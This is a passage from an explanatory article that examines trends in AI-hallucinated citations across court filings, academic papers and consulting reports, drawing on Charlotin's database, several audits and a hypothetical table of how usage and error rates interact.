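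Topaz's distinction makes more sense than automatic retraction, but it counts against KPMG. A machine-learning team still has its own experiment as evidence if a background reference is false, whereas KPMG's case studies had no evidence except their sources. They were closer to review articles, which summarize other people's work, and Topaz's group found a 57% higher rate of fabrication in reviews than in other papers.

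### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the longest public list of AI-generated false citations, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases eleven months earlier.

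The database had 11 US cases from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from 2026 as of late July, according to Langham (2026). Most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves, but large law firms make the same mistake. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious New York firm, said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing, according to a New York Times article that Zhao and colleagues cite.

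The number of new cases then started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19% in six months. By 23 November he had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

The drop between the first quarter and the third may shrink, because Charlotin will probably find more cases from the latest quarters. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database had only 712 cases at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures cover all countries and go by the date of the decision, he has since added about 230 older cases.

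The database is also a poor measure of how many false citations lawyers file. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't track all fake citations. A case enters the database only if someone notices the error and a judge writes about it, often long after the filing. Few judges were looking for invented cases in 2023, and now many are. The database could miss more cases in the future if judges get so used to false citations that they stop mentioning them.

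Other trackers use different rules. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 cases by late October, but his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. It would be a mistake to add his total to Charlotin's or to compare the two.

### More AI use and fewer errors per citation

The total number of false citations depends on how many citations people take from AI tools, how many of those are false, and how many of the false ones people catch. AI tools can improve while the total still rises. The figures below are hypothetical:

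| Year | Citations people take from AI | Share that are false | False citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3 | 1,200,000 | 1% | 12,000 |

In the second year the tools are much more accurate, but people use them ten times as much, so the number of false citations triples. In the third year most people who want the tools already have them, so use hardly grows, and the total falls.

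Real tools have improved in roughly this way. Rao and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and its successor, GPT-4, fabricated 18%. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Hosseini and Resnik accept that the rate has dropped for some tools but doubt that the problem will go away completely.

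AI use has meanwhile grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Few summer associates are left to start using AI, so lawyers may be close to the third year of the example. That would fit Charlotin's falling numbers, though the survey covered only one group and most of his cases don't involve lawyers.

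Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv subfields that used LLMs more for writing also had more hallucinated references. The correlation was 0.44, so differences in AI use account for about a fifth of the variation. This makes AI use a likely cause, but other factors may also contribute, such as how carefully people in each field check their references. In the GhostCite survey, 41.5% of the 94 researchers who gave valid responses said they pasted in formatted references without checking them.

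It is unclear which tools are responsible. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise came 18 months after ChatGPT's release because tools with web search had begun to generate citations automatically. Tay attributes almost all of the fabrications to ordinary chatbots that don't look anything up. Neither has data on which tools the authors used. If Tay is right, fabrications should become less common as people switch to tools with search. KPMG's endnotes, most of which probably lead to real pages, suggest that a different problem may then grow.

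Both academic audits would have missed that problem because they test whether a source exists, and KPMG's worst errors were claims that real sources didn't support. Zhao and colleagues think such errors are more common than invented titles and much harder to detect. Invented references could therefore become less common while unsupported claims increase.

### What this means for consulting reports

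The academic rates may not hold for consulting reports. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, a report with 45 citations would have about 0.2 hallucinated ones on average, and even at SSRN's rate it would have fewer than one. GPTZero counted 16 in *Total Experience*. Either KPMG's report had far more than a typical consulting report, or consulting reports generally have many more than academic papers, but one report isn't enough to tell which.

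Zhao and colleagues expect error rates to be higher outside science, such as in government reports and companies' internal documents, because there are fewer catalogues and checks. This prediction is plausible and would apply to consulting reports too, but their method couldn't test it on KPMG's endnotes because it would have excluded nearly all of them as non-academic.

No study appears to have properly tested whether false citations are becoming more common. A proper test would take a random sample of reports from the same firms for each year since about 2019. Reviewers who didn't know each report's year would check whether the cited sources exist and support the claims. They would have to allow for web pages that have since disappeared, which would otherwise make older reports look worse than they were. They would also need copies of withdrawn reports, because leaving those out would make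 recent years look better than they were.

The data support only the modest conclusion that AI-made false citations in consulting reports have increased from practically none. LLMs can't have caused any before consultants used them, and Deloitte has since blamed AI tools for the citation errors in its Australian report, in a letter to the government though not in the corrected report. Nobody knows what share of reports has such citations, whether consultants now make more citation errors in total than in 2019, or whether the number rose or fell during 2026.
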